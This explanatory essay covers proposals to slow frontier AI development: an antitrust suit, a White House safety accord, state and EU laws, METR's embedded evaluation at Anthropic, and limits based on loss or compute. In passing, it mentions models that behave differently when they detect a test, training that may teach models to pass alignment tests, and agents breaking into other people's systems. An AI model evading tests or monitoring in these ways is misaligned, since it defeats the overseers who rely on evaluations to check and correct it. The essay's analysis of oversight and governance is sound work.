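The first such case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, came on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which makes subscriptions less valuable. They ask the court to block the agreement and award subscribers three times their losses. If, for example, a slowdown made 10 million subscriptions worth $2 a month less, the tripled damages for one year would be $720 million.

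The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance, so on its account the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It also cites the July employee statement as an early sign of coordination. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint doesn't accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns.

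*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. This is close to the argument from consent, although the plaintiffs use it against a joint slowdown.

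The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint can't rest only on rivals behaving alike, because they may have made the same decision independently. The executives' vague posts in September may not be enough. However, three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Those discussions could matter more than the posts. The case was still at the complaint stage when the press last reported on it, in September.

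### A waiver, guidance or a law?

Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem, writing that the government should help the companies talk, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law "to begin the work of providing this confidence." The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that Altman's reply shows they went ahead anyway.

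The two positions may be compatible. Companies can probably compare test methods without an antitrust waiver, but they would probably need one to agree on how fast to improve their models. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, an analysis by the antitrust lawyer Miller, finds more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate about a waiver suggests.

The companies' request has met suspicion in Washington. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A company could sincerely want both, since talks can start sooner than a law can pass, but once it had the exemption, it would have less need for the law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as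 seeking an exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than Amodei's waiver for conversations. Some senators were more receptive and tried to add an exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competitors who slow AI for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted government guidance. One said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another worried that if regulators could excuse a loss of competition for the sake of safety, they would soon excuse it for other fashionable causes. A third thought the developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and preferred regulation in advance. The Chamber is a business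 lobby and chose the panel, so the answers may not represent the profession, but the experts had no obvious reason to be harder on the companies than their colleagues would be.

Guidance could come fairly soon. The Justice Department and the FTC are revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which date from 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The department can also tell companies, in a business review letter, whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. But such a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so it wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' suit.

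In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They still want safety talks to continue, and they propose a way to organize them until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution. If Congress required companies to stop development at certain levels of capability, they could all obey without conspiring. Elected legislators would choose the limit, which would partly meet the demand for consent, at least for Americans. But Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon. President Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

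## What rules could slow the frontier, and how would anyone check?

Legislators who wanted to slow frontier AI would have to decide what to limit and who would check compliance. Amodei's plan covers most of the options. In September he proposed three steps. Companies would let in embedded evaluators, democratic governments would work with the industry to govern the pace, and the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. In November he added five principles for American legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

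The table adds a voluntary promise, which is milder than any of these, and a ban, which is stricter:

| Rule | What it slows | Who enforces it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | Whatever the company chooses | The company | Breaking it costs little |
| Risk assessment | Release, until the company has written a report | A regulator | The company judges itself |
| Outside testing | Release, until the testers finish | A regulator or the testers | The danger arises before release |
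| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | The evaluators, if the law backs them | The company limits what they see or publish |
| Limit on AI-run research | The use of new models to build their successors | Evaluators with access to internal records | Companies use the new model indirectly |
| Common limit on capability | Training beyond a measured level | A referee whom nobody has yet named | The measure misses real progress |
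| Ban | All work on the most advanced AI | Governments | Secret or foreign projects continue |

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies promised:

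1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't break into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. A committee of independent directors hears from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

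The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

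There is a reasonable case that self-policing is enough. AI companies understand their models better than any agency does, and they can change a safeguard in days, while a law might take years and end up describing models nobody uses. Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks in April without being ordered to. Companies also need customers to trust them. At the signing, Huang said "safety is how trust is earned", and a bank that saw one company's agents break into other people's computers might well buy from a competitor. Voluntary standards also avoid some of the burden that compulsory ones can place on small companies.

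But this argument doesn't fully answer premise 2, which is about people who aren't customers. A company that skips an audit under the accord pays no fine, so in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company would still gain by racing unless customers or recruits punished it heavily enough. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI had some monitoring and internal critics, much like the first two layers, but its executives set the critics' warnings aside, according to a New York Times story published on the day of the signing. The other two layers could help, since an outside auditor might have taken those warnings to the directors. But directors answer to shareholders, who gain from an early release, and outsiders like Hugging Face have no seat on the board.

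### What the law already requires

Congress has not passed a law specifically on frontier model safety, so the main binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety plan, summarize their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

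The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue and order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

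California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion takes in about every ten minutes. The European Union could fine the same company $1.5 billion.

None of these laws sets a pace for AI development. They slow a company only by the time it needs to do the paperwork and tests and to fix any dangers it has to fix. The European rules also apply mainly to models on the European market, so they have less effect on a model that an American company uses only for its own research. The US government can act faster with other powers, as it did in June when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its best models, but companies don't know in advance what an emergency order will require.

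Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier safety but would let federal law override state law on more ordinary matters, such as labeling AI-made content. Companies often complain that different rules in 50 states are expensive to follow. That is a better argument for passing a strong federal law than for blocking state laws before one exists.

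### Outside tests

A company that assesses its own models has a reason to be optimistic, so Amodei's second principle adds outside testing and auditing. Testers examine what a model can do, and auditors check whether the company followed its own procedures. If an agency could also block a release, as Amodei proposed in June, a company would have to fix a dangerous model before selling it.

The main weakness of testing models before release is that some of the dangers arise earlier. A month of tests delays release by a month but may not slow the growth of capabilities at all. The results can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

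In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, worries that people are discussing audits before anyone knows how to do them, and writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to pass them. Without accepted rules like the ones accountants use to check a company's books, an AI auditor may have only the company's word that its tests measure what they are meant to. This is a reason to publish the evidence, so that other researchers can find the mistakes in it.

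### METR inside Anthropic

Evaluators embedded in an AI company can see what happens before release. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given a team from METR employee-like access. It compares embedding evaluators to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the information and report their conclusions.

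*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as its own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports. It can remove information only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are better than those for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which Anthropic could have vetoed, though it was published without redactions.

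METR had already begun a more ambitious project in August, to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results, which METR published on November 5. The project took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

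METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score:

| Method | Recent speed compared with the earlier period |
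|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. AI was thus a long way from full recursive self-improvement, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon make such contributions.

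The public can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep competitors from using it. The missing material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information from this report. The terms it announced in October limit removals to narrow categories, so we can't judge from this assessment how well those newer terms work.

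Even so, METR's access revealed something the public would probably not have learned otherwise. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but made the company sound further from the threshold than it was.

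The most worrying detail is that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. Evaluators would need to make this kind of check if companies promised to slow down, but Anthropic was able to call it off, which a bank can't do with an examination.

This supports part of the criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), where Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR itself reported that a member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticizing redactions might affect its future access. Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check at all, since METR published findings that made Anthropic's earlier statement look too reassuring. But METR could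 do that only because Anthropic gave it access. A law could give evaluators a right to continued access, a right to see particular records, and a regulator to call when a company refuses.

### A speed limit on AI-run research

Evaluators can report that a company is moving dangerously fast, but they can't slow it down without a rule to enforce. Amodei's fourth principle would provide one. In its clearest version, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to help build its successors. They could still sell the model during that time, so customers would lose little directly. Evaluators could check compliance by looking at who used the model and for what.

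Companies could still get around the rule. If it applied only to a model that scored at least five points higher on a capability index, a company could introduce two four-point improvements without waiting. Researchers could also use the new model to write better training data for an older one, then use the older one for the research. Embedded evaluators might notice such tricks, which is one reason the third and fourth principles belong together.

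A different rule would slow research once AI had accelerated it by a certain amount. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold of this kind for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a company crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic said only, in its share prospectus, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which Cotra did not work on, found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed a related early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

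METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic has a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it doesn't establish whether the company is above or below a threshold of 2. Whoever decides how to treat that uncertainty in effect decides whether the company must slow down. A law could require the company to stop unless it showed it was below the threshold, or let it continue until someone showed it was above. With these figures, the first version would stop Anthropic and the second wouldn't.

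### Measuring progress by pretraining loss

A limit on capability that applied equally to every company would require a shared measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 22, 2026) proposes pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it to follow instructions or solve problems.

To measure the loss, researchers give the model text that it hasn't seen. They record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, and calculate

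*loss = average of −ln p*

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. If a model gives each correct token a 50 percent chance, its loss is about 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. In this case the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, so better prediction is the best early sign of new abilities. He expects further transformative abilities when the loss on OpenAI's test text falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss in that range means the model gives the correct token a typical probability of about 50 percent, compared with about 41 percent at a loss of 0.9.

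*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal that developers commit to "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people had improved at understanding and monitoring AI in some specific way, for example by inventing a successor to monitoring written reasoning. They would then set another limit. Unlike a fixed waiting period, this would give them more time when the safety problem was harder.

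OpenAI's data suggest that such a limit could soon matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.7 would take eight years at the old rate but less than 14 months at the new one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change is partly an artifact of the measurement.

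Companies' published loss figures aren't directly comparable, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a 25 percent chance. One treats the word as a single token, so its loss is 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a 50 percent chance, so its loss per token is 0.69, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make its models look closer to a limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of words would fix this if everyone used the same text.

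### Kaplan's reply

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve and his objections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes them and gives his figures. The ability scores come from Anthropic's capability index, and readers should not compare the loss figures of the two companies:

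| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | About the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first drawback is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly then.

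Kaplan's second objection is that companies can change the figure by adjusting how they train or test a model. Under a limit on loss, a company would want its model to look like a worse predictor than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would spot that at once but might miss subtler versions, so they would need to read the training code and data.

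The third drawback is that companies held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. The training problems that OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026 make this a serious concern. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that companies could spend the delay finding better ways to train, which would create an overhang.

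Pachocki had acknowledged some of these problems, including the gains that come after pretraining, and his proposal allows for "other measurements", so the disagreement is smaller than it may seem. Kaplan wants to combine measures of a model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and he plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Cheating on several measures at once is harder than cheating on one. But companies would have to agree in advance what to do when the measures conflict, as loss and ability do for GPT-4.5 and o3. The ability score also has weaknesses, because the best models already get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks.

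Larsen and colleagues support Pachocki's limit even in its simple form, provided a reasonable third party referees it. They would prefer to limit research on better training algorithms too, so that companies don't accumulate unused methods that someone could steal. They see the limit as a first standard that people could improve. Even a flawed limit would slow companies somewhat, but it would do less good if companies cited it as a reason to reject other limits.

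### Limits on computing power

A government could avoid some of these difficulties by limiting how much computing power companies use to train a model. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without understanding the training method, and a company can't easily hide a large data center. This makes a limit on computing power easier to check than a limit on loss, which is especially useful in an agreement with China.

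But computing power is also a poor measure of ability. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing AI laws that assumed better models would come from ever larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A limit on pretraining compute would miss those gains, as loss does. A limit on all training compute would include reinforcement learning but still miss better algorithms. If algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, after two years a training run of 10²⁶ operations could produce what once took 9 × 10²⁶.

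A company could therefore build much stronger models without crossing California's threshold. Legislators could lower the threshold every year, but it would then cover more small developers whose models are far from the frontier. They could also add a test of ability, but that would bring back the measurement problems a compute limit was supposed to avoid.

### A ban

The strictest option, which Senator Sanders supports, is to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Companies would have to stop building such systems rather than show that they were safe enough, and the federal government would enforce the ban. If the law prohibited every training run above a certain size, inspectors would only have to find out whether one was taking place, not judge whether a company's alignment research was good.

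A ban would also fit the view that no company should be allowed to risk everyone's lives. It would have the largest downsides of any rule here, because patients and others would go without the banned systems for as long as it lasted. Foreign companies could continue unless their governments agreed to the same ban, and a secret project would have more to gain once law-abiding competitors had stopped.

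The government would also have to define which AI counts as most advanced. If the limit was too low, the ban would cover useful models that had done little harm, and if it was too high, the ban might come too late. Pachocki can't say which abilities will appear at a loss of 0.7, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of stopping AI development, observed that nobody had predicted which would appear at earlier levels either. A ban on training larger models might not prevent superintelligence. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training would be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build something smarter without exceeding the limit.
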